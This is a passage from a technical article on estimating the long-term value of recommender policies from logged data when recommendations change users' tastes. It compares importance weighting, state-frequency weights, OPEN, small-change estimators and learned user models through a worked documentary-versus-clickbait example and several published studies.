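A two-week live test would also favour sensational clips. Users newly assigned to always D would average 0.18 clicks a week, against 0.50 for always S. With 1,000 users in each group, the difference would be more than 20 standard errors. The test would correctly measure the first two weeks, but using it to choose a permanent policy would be a mistake.

*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) explains that the usual analysis of a live test, which subtracts one group's average from the other's, is mathematically equivalent to a form of inverse propensity weighting. The "action" is the policy a user receives, and the propensity is the chance of being assigned to it. But a live test has the important advantage that its users stay with their policies, so changes in the users will appear in the averages if the test lasts long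 enough.

Jeunen's proposed improvement gives up that advantage. His estimator weights each response by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of showing the item. Responses to items that both policies are equally likely to show get no weight, because they add noise without helping to tell the policies apart. This can shrink the variance greatly, but it requires users in both groups to respond to an item in the same way. Suppose a firm compares policies that show documentaries 90% and 10% of the time, splits users evenly, and waits until both groups have settled. The plain difference in averages correctly puts the first policy ahead by 0.062 clicks a week. Jeunen's estimator pools the documentary responses of both groups and puts the first policy behind by 0.009 clicks a week. Sakhi and colleagues avoid this error by weighting each user's whole history instead of single items.

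The same limit applies when firms check offline estimates against live results. In *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, Narita, Yasui and Yata (2021) used unusually good data from CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company that randomly assigned its advertisement-design algorithms. They predicted one algorithm's click rate from another's log, and their version of the doubly robust estimator came closer to the observed rate than the usual estimators did. This is good evidence that their estimator handles propensities and response models well. It would be evidence about lasting changes in users only if each person had stayed with one algorithm long enough to change.

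A recent example comes from Netflix, which chooses the artwork and video preview each member sees for a title. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, use inverse propensity weighting as their main offline measure. A small share of traffic gets randomly chosen images or previews, and the system logs the exact propensities, which they consider the most important factor in making offline results track live ones. Two new preview models had offline gains of 0.332% and 0.380% over the existing model, and streaming gains of 0.187% and 0.193% in a five-week live test. The live gains are too close together to be much help in ranking the two models, but they support the offline finding that both beat the existing one.

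Kong and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased for what a new policy would have earned if deployed. That is reasonable when the policy chooses between pictures of the same film, which probably does little to change anyone's taste in films. It would be much less reasonable if the policy chose the films, and a five-week test would not necessarily expose the problem. In the worked example, always D averages 0.29 over five weeks and still clearly loses.

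### When the standard estimators are good enough

The standard estimators suit short horizons. For example, a firm choosing a banner for a weekend sale only needs to know how its current users will respond that weekend.

A standard estimate stays useful for longer when users change slowly. If users in the example moved between states at a hundredth of the stated rates, the mix in the log would be the same, but the click rate of always D would rise only from 0.134 to 0.146 in 13 weeks. An estimate of 0.134 would be adequate for planning the quarter. The long-run click rate would still be 0.60, but users would take years to approach it.

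The estimates are also accurate when the target policy resembles the logging policy, since similar policies produce similar users. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), results should be accurate when the two policies are similar, the environment changes slowly and there are few states and actions. The following table gives the standard estimators' results, computed from the original log, for target policies that show more and more documentaries.

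| Documentaries under the target policy | Standard estimate | True long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the logging policy) | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 12% | 0.456 | 0.457 |
| 20% | 0.427 | 0.434 |
| 50% | 0.317 | 0.400 |
| 80% | 0.208 | 0.471 |
| 100% | 0.134 | 0.600 |

Much everyday work falls in the upper rows. Jeunen says that most updates to production models are incremental, so the old and new versions often choose the same items. For such comparisons, an offline estimate can be more accurate than a live test of the same size. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports 10,000 simulated comparisons of two fairly similar algorithms. Comparing the averages from a live test led to choosing the worse algorithm 27% of the time, while inverse propensity weighting on one algorithm's log did so 9% of the time.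 The offline estimates for both algorithms use the same log entries, so their chance errors tend to be correlated and largely cancel in the comparison. Bias from induced shift need not cancel. In the worked example, it is 0.47 for always D and zero for always S.

Many teams use the estimates only to screen policies. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, describe how this is done at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that chooses among five push notifications and learns only weeks later whether a user made a purchase or booking. They apply the doubly robust estimator to a log of randomly chosen notifications. In a simulation where earlier messages had no effect on later users, the estimator gave a gain of 104% for a personalized policy, when the true gain was 100%. They use the offline results to shortlist policies and a live test to make the final choice.

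Screening does the most harm when the best policy is far from the current one, because a policy that fails the screen never gets a live test. Always D would fail any screen based on these estimates. The firm couldn't get there safely by small steps either, because the true long-run level falls as the share of documentaries rises from 10% to about 45%, and it doesn't regain its starting point until the share is nearly 80%. Even with accurate estimates, a team that moved gradually would see a loss at each step and turn back. It would have to evaluate the whole change at once, and the standard estimates are least accurate for changes that large.

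## Estimators that follow each user over time

The standard estimators undervalue the always D policy because they treat every week as a separate event, so a user's third documentary in a row counts the same as the first. Most logs include user IDs, so an evaluator can join each user's entries into a sequence. A few users will, by chance, have seen documentaries two or three weeks in a row, and their clicks are evidence of how always D affects users.

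### Weighting the whole history

The most direct method multiplies the importance weights of all a user's weeks together. Let hₛ be everything the log records about a user before the choice in week s. The weight for week t is

ρₜ = [π(a₀ | h₀) / μ(a₀ | h₀)] × … × [π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)],

and the estimate of V(t; π, b) is the average of ρₜ × rₜ over users.

This works even if tastes change unseen. Let uₛ be the part of user state that the log leaves out. Under the logging policy, the probability of one complete path through week t is

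p(u₀, h₀; b) × Πₛ μ(aₛ | hₛ) × P(rₛ, uₛ₊₁, hₛ₊₁ | uₛ, hₛ, aₛ).

The expression for the target policy is the same, with π in place of μ. Dividing one by the other cancels the starting population and every P term, leaving only ρₜ. *Estimating Dynamic Marginal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (Lai and Wager, 2026) gives the same factorization for users whose responses may depend on their whole past. The evaluator doesn't need to know how tastes change, because a user in a given state reacts to an item the same way whichever policy chose it.

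In the worked example, suppose we follow 29,000 users for two weeks. The logging policy shows documentaries in both weeks to 290 of them, of whom 20 start neutral and 270 habituated. The first documentary returns 54 of the habituated users to neutral, so the second week has 74 neutral and 216 habituated users, who click 66 times. Each click has a weight of 100, so the estimate is 66 × 100 / 29,000 = 0.228. This is the true value of always D in week 1, and calculating it doesn't require knowing any user's state.

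The cancellation requires both policies to choose items using only what the log records. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that work in this area almost always assumes this condition, called sequential ignorability. Suppose an editor reads complaints that never enter the log and sends documentaries to the people who complained. Users with long runs of documentaries would then differ from other users in ways the weights can't correct. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) shows that traditional methods don't apply when the logging policy acts on an unrecorded state. An automated recommender can meet the condition if the firm logs all its inputs and the propensities.

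### Why long histories run out of data

The always-D policy first overtakes the always-S policy in week 7. Estimating its value in that week requires users who saw documentaries in all eight weeks from week 0 to week 7. The logging policy shows a documentary with probability 0.1 each week, so each user has a 10⁻⁸ probability of such a run. The average over users is still unbiased, but with 29,000 users it will almost certainly be zero. In the very rare case that a user qualifies, a single click adds 100,000,000 / 29,000, or about 3,400, to the estimate, even though the true value is below one.

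A longer log helps somewhat. In a settled population, any eight consecutive weeks can serve as a window, so a year of data gives 45 overlapping windows per user. Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, use this idea to build an estimator that weights each response by only the last few decisions and averages over all windows. Using only a few decisions keeps the weights small, but the estimate then describes users who have had the new policy only briefly.

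| Consecutive weeks of D | Value estimated | Shortfall from the long-run 0.60 | Windows needed for 100 usable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.466 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.372 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.362 | 0.238 | 1 million |
| 8 | 0.502 | 0.098 | 10 billion |
| 13 | 0.568 | 0.032 | 1,000 trillion |

The first row is the standard estimate. In the eight-week row, a hundred usable windows give a standard error of only about 0.05.

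Hu and Wager prove how fast the error falls when the evaluator picks the best length for the amount of data. The rate depends on how different the two policies are and how quickly users forget earlier treatment. With the worked example's figures, their formula implies that halving the guaranteed error takes about 5,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary average. They also prove that no estimator can guarantee a faster rate given only those two facts. Their proof gives each user a hidden level that rises by one each time they receive the treatment and resets as soon as they don't. If only the top level affects the reward, a log with almost no unbroken runs of treatment long enough to reach that level contains almost no evidence about its effect.

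### Whose future the estimate describes

The starting population cancels from the weights, so the estimate applies only to that population. Weights on last year's decisions can't correct for how the service shaped its users in earlier years. If the log goes back to the day each user joined, the same method can start there and estimate the value for new users. Otherwise, it estimates the value for users whom the old policy had already shaped.

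These estimators also require that users not affect one another, because the weights correct for the items a user saw but not for what everyone else saw. In the log, someone who saw a run of documentaries still had friends who mostly watched sensational clips. After a full launch of the new policy, what those friends watched would change too.

### Weighting by how often each state occurs

We can avoid the long product if the log records user state. Instead of searching for people with the right history, we ask how common each state would be under the target policy and reweight the users to match. Let d_π(s) and d_μ(s) be the long-run shares of users in state s under the two policies. Each response gets the weight

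[d_π(s) / d_μ(s)] × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)].

We can find d_π without running the target policy, because in a settled population as many users enter each state as leave it. In one week of the worked example, 540 of the 2,700 habituated users who see a documentary return to neutral, and none of the 200 neutral users who see one become habituated. Under always D, everyone would therefore end up neutral. Neutral users make up 2/29 of the log and would make up all of the new population, so their state weight is 14.5. Multiplying by 10 for the choice of item gives a weight of 145. Neutral users shown documentaries clicked 120 times, so the estimate is 145 × 120 / 29,000 = 0.60. Apart from chance variation, one week of entries and each user's state the following week are enough to recover the long-run level exactly.

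Logs rarely record users' tastes. With no recorded state, every state weight is one and the estimate is again 0.134. A proxy helps only to the extent that it captures the relevant part of user state. Using the item a user saw last week as the state gives an estimate of 0.228, the same as from two-week runs.

The logging policy must also leave some users in every state that the target policy would produce. Hu and Wager point out that an analyst can check this only when the whole state is observed. As Chandak and colleagues explain, these methods also assume that the data come from a settled distribution and that users can return to any state. That may be reasonable for a person's appetite for documentaries, but nobody can become a first-time user again, and a service can't return to last year's public mood.

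*Estimating Long-term Effects from Experimental Data* (2022), a conference talk, describes a related approach that uses short experiments to estimate average engagement once customers' behaviour settles. The approach assumes that this behaviour follows fixed transition rules. Weekly and seasonal variation often breaks that assumption, so the talk also presents a version that relaxes it, and reports tests of both versions on synthetic data and data from an online store.

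### Why a recent window is not enough

Relying on recent data seems sensible when tastes are changing. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019) analyse this remedy for single-interaction weighting in *When People Change their Mind*. They assume that a policy's value changes by at most k from one interaction to the next. Each log entry gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's value at the time it was logged, so an entry that is j steps old has a bias of at most jk as an estimate of today's value. The average of all t entries has a bias of at most k(t − 1)/2. This bound grows with the length of the log, so collecting more data can make the estimate of today's value worse.

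They propose two moving averages. One uses only the latest τ entries, which limits the bias to k(τ − 1)/2, however long the log becomes. The other keeps every entry but multiplies its weight by a constant factor below one for each step of age. In both, a shorter memory increases the variance because it leaves fewer entries to average. They also show how to adjust the memory as the log grows, using the difference between moving averages at two dates to estimate how fast the value is changing.

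Jagerman and colleagues tested this on listening records from LastFM and bookmarks from Delicious. They grouped users into ten clusters of friends, then created one artificial user whose tastes moved from one cluster's to the next over a million interactions. With gradual changes on LastFM, the mean squared error fell from 0.0060 for the standard estimator to 0.0017 for the sliding window and 0.0015 for the decaying average. With abrupt changes, it fell from 0.0078 to about 0.0030 for both. When tastes stayed constant, the standard estimator did best. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the memory lengths that minimized the error against the true values, which an evaluator with a real log wouldn't have.

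The artificial user's tastes change on a fixed schedule regardless of what the policy shows, so the experiment contains only passive drift. With induced shift, using a recent window can move the estimate in the wrong direction, because the data come from users who have been exposed to the old policy the longest. Suppose the service in the worked example starts with entirely neutral users and runs the logging policy for 26 weeks. The standard estimate for always D is 0.196 from the whole log and 0.135 from the last four weeks. The four-week estimate is more accurate for next week but further from the long-run level of 0.60.

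### OPEN: learning how a policy's value changes

Chandak and colleagues try to forecast the change that would follow a switch of policy. Their method, OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains), assumes that a policy's value may change, but by the same rule in every period. If we know how well the target policy would do now and which policy will run in the meantime, we can use that rule to predict the target policy's average performance in the next period.

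The worked example satisfies this assumption. Let v be a user's chance of clicking on a documentary, which is 0.6 for neutral users and 0.1 for habituated ones. After a week of documentaries, a neutral user is still at 0.6, while a habituated user's chance rises to 0.2 on average. Both cases fit the line

next v = 0.12 + 0.8 × current v.

If we start from today's average of 0.134 and apply the line repeatedly, we get the true click rate in every later week. But we have to estimate the line from a log that contains only items and clicks.

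OPEN first uses importance weights to estimate how the target policy would have performed in each past period. Fitting a line to those estimates would show how its performance changes while the logging policy is running, which is the mistake the running robot illustrated earlier. OPEN therefore also multiplies the later period's estimate by the earlier period's weight, to measure how performance changes when the target policy is running. In the worked example, this amounts to using pairs of weeks in which the user saw a documentary both times.

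The next obstacle is noise in OPEN's estimates of current performance. Using a noisy measurement as the input to a regression makes the fitted line too flat, even with unlimited data. For example, a simplified version of the method might pool three weeks of logs from 29 million users, of whom about 29,000 see documentaries every week. Regressing third-week clicks directly on second-week clicks gives a slope of 0.22 instead of 0.8, because one click reveals little about a person's underlying chance of clicking. The forecast then levels off at 0.32 and wrongly ranks always D below always S.

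OPEN corrects for this by using the previous period's estimate as an instrument, meaning a variable that is related to current performance but unrelated to the error in measuring it. In the simplified version, we split the 29,000 users by whether they clicked in the first week.

| First week | Click rate in the second week | Click rate in the third week |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.323 | 0.378 |
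| Did not click | 0.213 | 0.290 |

People who clicked in the first week are more likely to be neutral, so they keep clicking more, but chance variation in that click does not affect chance variation in the second week. The gap between people who clicked in the first week and those who did not is 0.110 in the second week and 0.088 in the third. Dividing the third-week gap by the second-week gap gives the correct slope of 0.8. Applying the fitted line repeatedly gives the forecast. We needed only three-week runs, which have a probability of one in a thousand, to forecast eight or more weeks ahead.

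The estimate is still imprecise because small errors in the rule build up when we apply it many times. Even with 29 million users, the slope has a standard error of about 0.08. A slope of 0.72 would put the long-run level at 0.49, just below that of always S, and a slope of 0.88 would put it at 0.85.

### How OPEN performed in simulation

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulated domains, varying the speed of change and running 30 trials per setting. In each trial, the methods used 2,000 past episodes to predict the target policy's performance over the next 200.

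| Domain | What changes | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Toy robot | Running wears out the motors | The policy |
| Mountain car, a standard control problem | Driving fast reduces the engine's power | The policy |
| Treatment of type 1 diabetes | The patient's physiology moves back and forth between two settings | Outside factors |
| Dispatch of air ambulances | Emergencies vary in frequency, and heavily used ambulances get slower | Both |

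The experiments compared OPEN with three other estimators: weighted importance sampling, which ignores change; weighted importance sampling on only the last 400 episodes; and Pro-WLS, which extrapolates past trends and assumes the policy did not cause them. The bias of weighted importance sampling grew with the speed of change. Pro-WLS followed the changes better, and OPEN did better still, even in the diabetes domain, where the policy causes none of the change. When nothing was changing, weighted importance sampling was hard to improve on.

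OPEN includes a step to reduce variance, but its errors could still be large when change was fast. It also gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use OPEN unmodified where safety is at stake.

None of the four domains contains real users. The tests are good evidence that the two rounds of weighting and the instrument work when the assumption is roughly true, but they are no evidence that people's tastes follow such a rule. The logging and target policies also overlapped heavily. In three of the domains, the logging policy followed the target policy half the time and chose at random otherwise, so no single decision had a weight above two, compared with ten for a documentary in the worked example.

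The assumption is most doubtful when damage builds up without affecting current performance. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a motor that works normally until it breaks. Similarly, a user might keep clicking as usual while becoming fed up with a service and then delete the app, which OPEN could not have predicted from past click rates.

### Evaluating small changes

Several recent papers control the variance by estimating how long-term value would respond to a small change in the current policy, rather than the value of a very different policy. Lai and Wager call this response the marginal policy effect. For a small change, the effects of altering each decision add up, so the evaluator can consider one decision at a time and leave all later decisions to the logging policy. Each term then involves the weight for only one decision instead of a long product of weights.

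In the worked example, we can estimate the effect of showing slightly more documentaries by comparing users who happened to see a documentary this week with users who saw a sensational clip. The documentary group makes 0.366 fewer clicks this week, but 0.010 more next week, 0.007 more the week after, and so on, for a total later gain of 0.036. The long-run effect is therefore a loss of 0.330 clicks a week per unit of documentary share, or 0.0033 for each extra percentage point. This estimate is correct and includes the change in users' tastes, even though nobody recorded those tastes.

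The result holds only near the current policy. If we extended the same slope from 10% documentaries to 100%, we would predict 0.167 clicks a week, but the true level is 0.60.

Lai and Wager tested their estimator on simulated users with a hidden condition that affected both rewards and later records. They estimated the effect of slightly raising a continuous action, such as a price. With 1,000 users, ten periods and five recorded facts per user, the typical error was 10.7 for a fitted regression, 1.7 for weighting alone and 1.0 for their doubly robust estimator, which combines the two. The doubly robust estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 96% of runs, while the regression's contained it in none.

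An evaluator must also decide how many later weeks to count. *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (Johari, Peng and Xing, 2025) replaces each immediate outcome with the outcomes over a short window and bounds the resulting bias and variance, including when conditions drift. Longer windows capture more of the delayed effect but add more noise. In the worked example, counting this week and the next three captures about 64% of the later gain from a documentary.

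Uber has built a system on these ideas to measure how much late food deliveries cost it in the long run. In *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) treat a delay as the action and a customer's satisfaction as part of a hidden state. They assume that delays are effectively random among orders with the same recorded characteristics, such as time of day and order size. The system weights late and punctual orders to make them comparable, then compares how much the customers spend over the following weeks.

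The company keeps its real results confidential, so the published check is a simulation with 100,000 customers. In it, a faster dispatch method cut the delay rate by 4.15 percentage points. A simulated long-term experiment found that this raised customer value by 5.8%, although the effect was only 0.9% in the first week. From earlier logs, the system predicted a rise of 5.3% when it counted 56 days of later spending and 5.6% when it counted 70 days. A raw comparison of customers after late and punctual orders predicted a rise of 61% or more. Weighting with a neural network's estimates of delay probabilities still gave 17% to 20%, so the method depends heavily on how well those probabilities are estimated.

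This is encouraging, but the researchers built the simulator to satisfy their key assumption about delays. They also note that neither the prediction nor the experiment includes spillovers between customers. For example, if better service attracts more orders, couriers become busier and everyone's delays may increase.

### Choosing a method

Every method below needs overlap and known or well-estimated propensities, and none corrects for users' effects on one another.

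| Method | Main further assumption | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-history weights | Both policies act only on recorded information | The horizon is a few decisions, or the policies are very similar |
| Weights on the last few decisions | The same, and users soon forget earlier treatment | The log is very large and users adapt quickly |
| State-frequency weights | The log records all relevant user state, and users can return to each state | Good measures of user state exist and the long-run level is the target |
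| Moving averages | Tastes drift slowly, whatever the policy shows | The target is the value for today's users |
| OPEN | Past performance is enough to predict the next change, by a fixed rule | The policy causes gradual change and a point forecast is useful |
| Small-change estimators | The target policy is close to the logging policy, and delayed effects fade | The firm is adjusting an existing system |

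The worked example's log is a poor fit for all of these estimators when evaluating always D. The horizon is too long for whole-history weights, the log doesn't record taste, and the change is large. OPEN's assumption holds, but its forecast is too imprecise to settle the decision even with 29 million users. The firm could improve the log by measuring taste directly, for instance with a regular survey, or by showing some users documentaries for several weeks at a time. Without better data, it would have to fit an explicit model of how users change and rely on that model for the histories missing from the log.

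## Learned models of how users change

A learned user model describes how users in a given state respond to each item and how each item changes their state. The direct method models only the responses. The evaluator fits both parts to the log and then simulates the target policy week by week. The simulation can start from any population and run for any length of time, so it can produce the long histories that the log lacks. However, it relies on the fitted rules still holding in those histories, and the evaluator can't check this from the log.

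### What the model needs from the log

Suppose the log in the worked example recorded each user's taste every week. The logging policy picks items at random, so among users with the same taste, those who saw a documentary (D) are comparable to those who saw a sensational clip (S). One week of entries from 29,000 users gives these counts:

| Taste | Item shown | Users | Clicks | Users whose taste changed by the next week |
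|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | S | 1,800 | 900 | 540 |
| Neutral | D | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| Habituated | S | 24,300 | 12,150 | 0 |
| Habituated | D | 2,700 | 270 | 540 |

Dividing the last two columns by the number of users recovers every probability in the example. If we then simulate always D from the current mix of users, the click rate goes from 0.134 to 0.228 to 0.302 and eventually reaches the correct 0.60. State-frequency weights gave the same long-run rate from the same counts, but the model also gives the click rate for each week along the way, including the week when always D overtakes always S.

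The real log doesn't record taste, so a model could instead predict clicks from the items a user saw recently. This has the same drawback as weighting by only the last few decisions. With one week of memory, the simulated click rate for always D levels off at 0.228, and a longer memory requires runs of documentaries that are too rare in the log.

Another option is to treat taste as a hidden variable and assume how it affects clicks. Suppose an analyst assumes that neutral users click on half of all documentaries, when the true figure is 60%, and gets everything else right. The model can still match the observed click rates on a first and second consecutive documentary exactly, by overestimating both the share of neutral users (8.6% instead of 6.9%) and the weekly rate of return to neutral (25% instead of 20%). For a third documentary it predicts 0.297, and the truth is 0.302. But its long-run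 forecast is 0.50, so always D appears only to tie with always S. With a log of a few million users, the analyst could detect the mistake from individual click patterns, because users click on both of two consecutive documentaries slightly more often than the model predicts.

Hidden taste causes a different error if the old system chose items to suit it. Suppose half of the users are permanently neutral and half are permanently habituated. The system knows each user's taste from information that is not logged, and it shows documentaries to neutral users 90% of the time and to habituated users 10% of the time. People who saw a documentary last week click on 59% of the documentaries they are shown this week, compared with 35% for people who saw a sensational clip. In a model with one week of memory, documentaries would appear to create a taste for documentaries, and the model's estimate would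 be 0.59 for always D and 0.50 for always S. But always D would actually get a click rate of 0.35 every week. As with whole-history weights, the remedy is to log everything the system uses to choose items.

### How Carroll and colleagues estimate preferences nobody records

The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues is for the realistic case in which users' preferences are hidden. At each step, a user sees a slate, which is a list of items, and picks one. The engagement the user gets from an item is the inner product u·x, where the vector u describes the user's current preferences and the vector x describes the item. Preferences are part of a larger internal state, which also includes anything else that affects future behaviour, such as what the user expects the feed to show next. Each slate can change this state, but the analyst sees only the slates and the choices.

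The method doesn't assume any particular rule for how users change, but it assumes the analyst knows how preferences lead to choices. In the experiments, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by exp(β u·x), where a larger β makes choices less random. Carroll and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind almost unavoidable, since otherwise the analyst would have to infer both the preferences and their effect on behaviour from choices alone. Even with this assumption, different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices.

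A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, takes a user's slates and choices so far and produces a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the items people picked. The network can therefore learn how preferences change even when none have been recorded.

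To evaluate a new policy, the analyst:

1. gives the network a user's real history and obtains a distribution over their next preferences;
2. lets the new policy choose a slate;
3. draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities;
4. adds the slate and the choice to the history, and repeats the process up to the chosen horizon.

Averaging many such simulations gives the expected preferences and behaviour at each future step. After the first step, part of the history is simulated, so an early mistake affects every later prediction.

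This procedure starts with users as the old policy left them. It is harder to estimate what a user would have become if the new policy had served them from the beginning. This matters because the old policy may already have pushed people to an extreme, in which case a forward simulation would show little further change. Carroll and colleagues use two more networks to make this estimate. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The second predicts how someone with those preferences would develop under a given policy, and is trained by reconstructing the histories that occurred. Some information is lost because the first network recovers only the preferences and not the rest of the user's internal state. In tests, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than those from forward simulation.

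Another difficulty may arise when the log starts long after users joined. In the worked example, the effect of a user's initial taste on their current taste shrinks by 29% a week under the logging policy. After 12 weeks, less than 2% of it remains, so later clicks would provide almost no information about the user's initial taste.

### The test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues checked estimated preferences using simulated users, whose true preferences are known. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and users start near 130 degrees. Their choices are most predictable if their preferences reach 270 degrees, with a smaller peak in predictability at 80 degrees. Predictable users produce more engagement, so a system that plans ahead has an incentive to move users to 270 degrees. The simulated users also tend to adopt preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy.

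The data consisted of 10,000 histories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. These histories were more varied than most real logs. In half of them, the logging policy chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even spread of all content 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates otherwise.

On held-out histories, the network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of change. It still worked when the choice model was moderately wrong, although larger errors did more damage. Reducing the error in the choice model also improved predictions of users' choices. A firm could measure the accuracy of those predictions on real data and use it to refine its assumptions.

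The harder test was to score new policies. The score adds up three measures of the items that users chose:

- engagement under the preferences users had at the time;
- engagement the same items would have produced under their initial preferences;
- engagement the same items would have produced under their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed with a random recommender.

A policy that makes people keen to watch something they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first measure and badly on the other two. Carroll and colleagues add the three measures as a hedge, because they don't think any one of them captures what is good for users.

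The researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time. The reward for unpenalized policies was current engagement alone, and the reward for penalized policies was the sum of all three measures. The researchers trained one policy of each kind on the true simulated users and another entirely inside the learned model.

| Policy | Trained on | True score | Estimated score | Error |
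|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 |
| Unpenalised | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 |
| Penalised | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |

The estimates correctly ranked both penalised policies far above both unpenalised ones, but reversed the order of the two penalised policies, which were close together. This is a good result for a method that never observes preferences. The penalised policy trained inside the learned model scored nearly as well as the one trained on true users.

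The errors are less reassuring because the estimates were too favourable to the policies that moved users most. Most of the excess came from the natural-preference measure. For the unpenalised policy trained in the learned model, the true value of this measure was −1.83, but the estimate was +1.48. People with natural preferences would on balance have disliked the chosen items, while the estimate implied that they would have liked them. The measure was meant to detect this kind of influence, but failed to do so when it was calculated from estimated preferences.

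### Why the estimates flattered the most influential policies

Carroll and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but it is most likely extrapolation. An unpenalised policy keeps pushing users in one direction, which almost never happens in the logged histories. The probability that ten randomly chosen concentrated slates all centre within 30 degrees of a given direction is less than one in ten million. The network therefore had to predict how users would respond to sustained pressure after training on histories that contained much less of it. The penalised policies required less extrapolation because they left users closer to where a random feed would have taken them, and half of the log came from a mostly random policy.

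The model's errors on the unpenalised policy trained on true users suggest that it underestimates how far users move. It underestimated the policy's current engagement (5.58 against a true 7.49) and overestimated the engagement the policy's items would have produced under initial preferences (1.28 against −0.08). The same tendency would make the model overrate policies that change users for the worse and underrate policies that help them recover, such as always D, whose advantage comes entirely from moving people.

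A similar pattern appears in robotics. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained a video model to predict the results of a robot's actions. The model undervalued policies whose actions resembled its training data and overvalued the others, but still ranked the policies correctly.

Policies can be ranked correctly despite large errors, because only the difference between two policies' errors affects their comparison. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives this difference exactly and points out that an error common to both policies cancels. In the test by Carroll and colleagues, the errors had opposite signs, so they did not cancel. They differed by about four points, but the ranking was still correct because the true gaps were about ten and twelve points. With the same errors, a true gap of three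 points would have been reversed.

Using the model to design policies is riskier than using it to compare them. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies on each of two simulated control tasks, and a learned model ranked them well, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80. But when they trained ten policies per task further against the learned model, true returns fell by an average of 22 points on one task and 29 on the other. The original policies' returns had ranged from about 40 to 116 and from 24 to 171, respectively. Choosing the best of many candidates can also be risky, since the top-ranked policy may be one whose return the model overestimated. On one task, the loss from trusting the model's top choice nearly doubled as the pool grew from 8 policies to 32, although on the other task it shrank.

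This may be why the unpenalised policy trained in the learned model had the largest error of the four. It can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained on true users could not have exploited the model's mistakes, and its estimate was still 2.58 too high.

Carroll and colleagues recognize that the network must generalize to histories it has never seen. They are hopeful that it can if the log comes from many diverse policies, which they think is likely in practice. Large firms do run many versions of their recommenders, but how much the versions differ matters more than how many there are. In the worked example, a hundred policies that each showed documentaries between 8% and 12% of the time would add almost no information about what a year of documentaries does to people, while one small group that saw only documentaries would add much more.

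They also acknowledge the test's limits. Real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world, and learning those changes might take far more data. They chose a setting where reinforcement learning would benefit from shifting preferences, which will not be true everywhere. A real application would need its own choice model. A preference that explains only what someone picks now may not capture what they want in the long run.

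### What real behaviour can check

A firm cannot observe users' preferences, so it has to check its model against their behaviour. Accurate click predictions are not enough, because evaluating a policy requires estimating total reward. *RL4RS* (2021), which introduces a dataset for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, fitted several standard user models to real responses. The models predicted individual responses well but made sizeable errors in estimating total reward.

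Overestimating a policy's value is sometimes less worrying than underestimating it. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that an overrated policy goes on to a live test, which reveals its true value, while an underrated one may never be tested live. This reasoning is sensible when the live test can detect the problem. With induced shift, however, a policy can raise clicks throughout a short test while changing people in ways they would object to, so an overestimate can also go uncorrected.

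*From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025) reports the most direct long-term check of a fitted simulator, using records from 1,262 Last.fm listeners who were mostly aged between 12 and 25 at the start. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera used a simple choice model that favours genres a person has played often or recently, and for each listener they chose the version that best matched six months of real listening. They then simulated those six months and four further years, retraining the recommender at every round, and compared the genres of newly discovered artists in the simulation with those of the artists the same people had really discovered.

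The simulated listeners became less similar to the real ones within months. For those who were 13 at the start, similarity on a scale from zero to one fell from 0.68 in the first four weeks to 0.58 after a year and about 0.50 by age 17. Alternative music's share of simulated discoveries went from 21% to 22%, while its share of real discoveries fell from 17% to 13%. The match deteriorated at every age, although Ungruh and colleagues had expected children in particular to be difficult to simulate.

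This is strong evidence against assuming that a good fit over six months will last for years, at least for a model this simple. It is weaker evidence about induced shift, because the real listeners never used the simulated recommender and were also growing up, following trends and hearing music from friends. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the mismatch came from passive drift and how much from modeling the effect of recommendations on taste incorrectly.

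### Simulated users built from language models

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models as simulated users. They usually give the model a description of a person and some of that person's history, then have it predict what the person would click on, buy or say. This is attractive for off-policy evaluation because a language model has already learned something about documentaries and sensational videos before it is given any logs, so it might make better guesses about unfamiliar histories than a network trained only on clicks. That leaves open whether anyone has tested those guesses on people who change.

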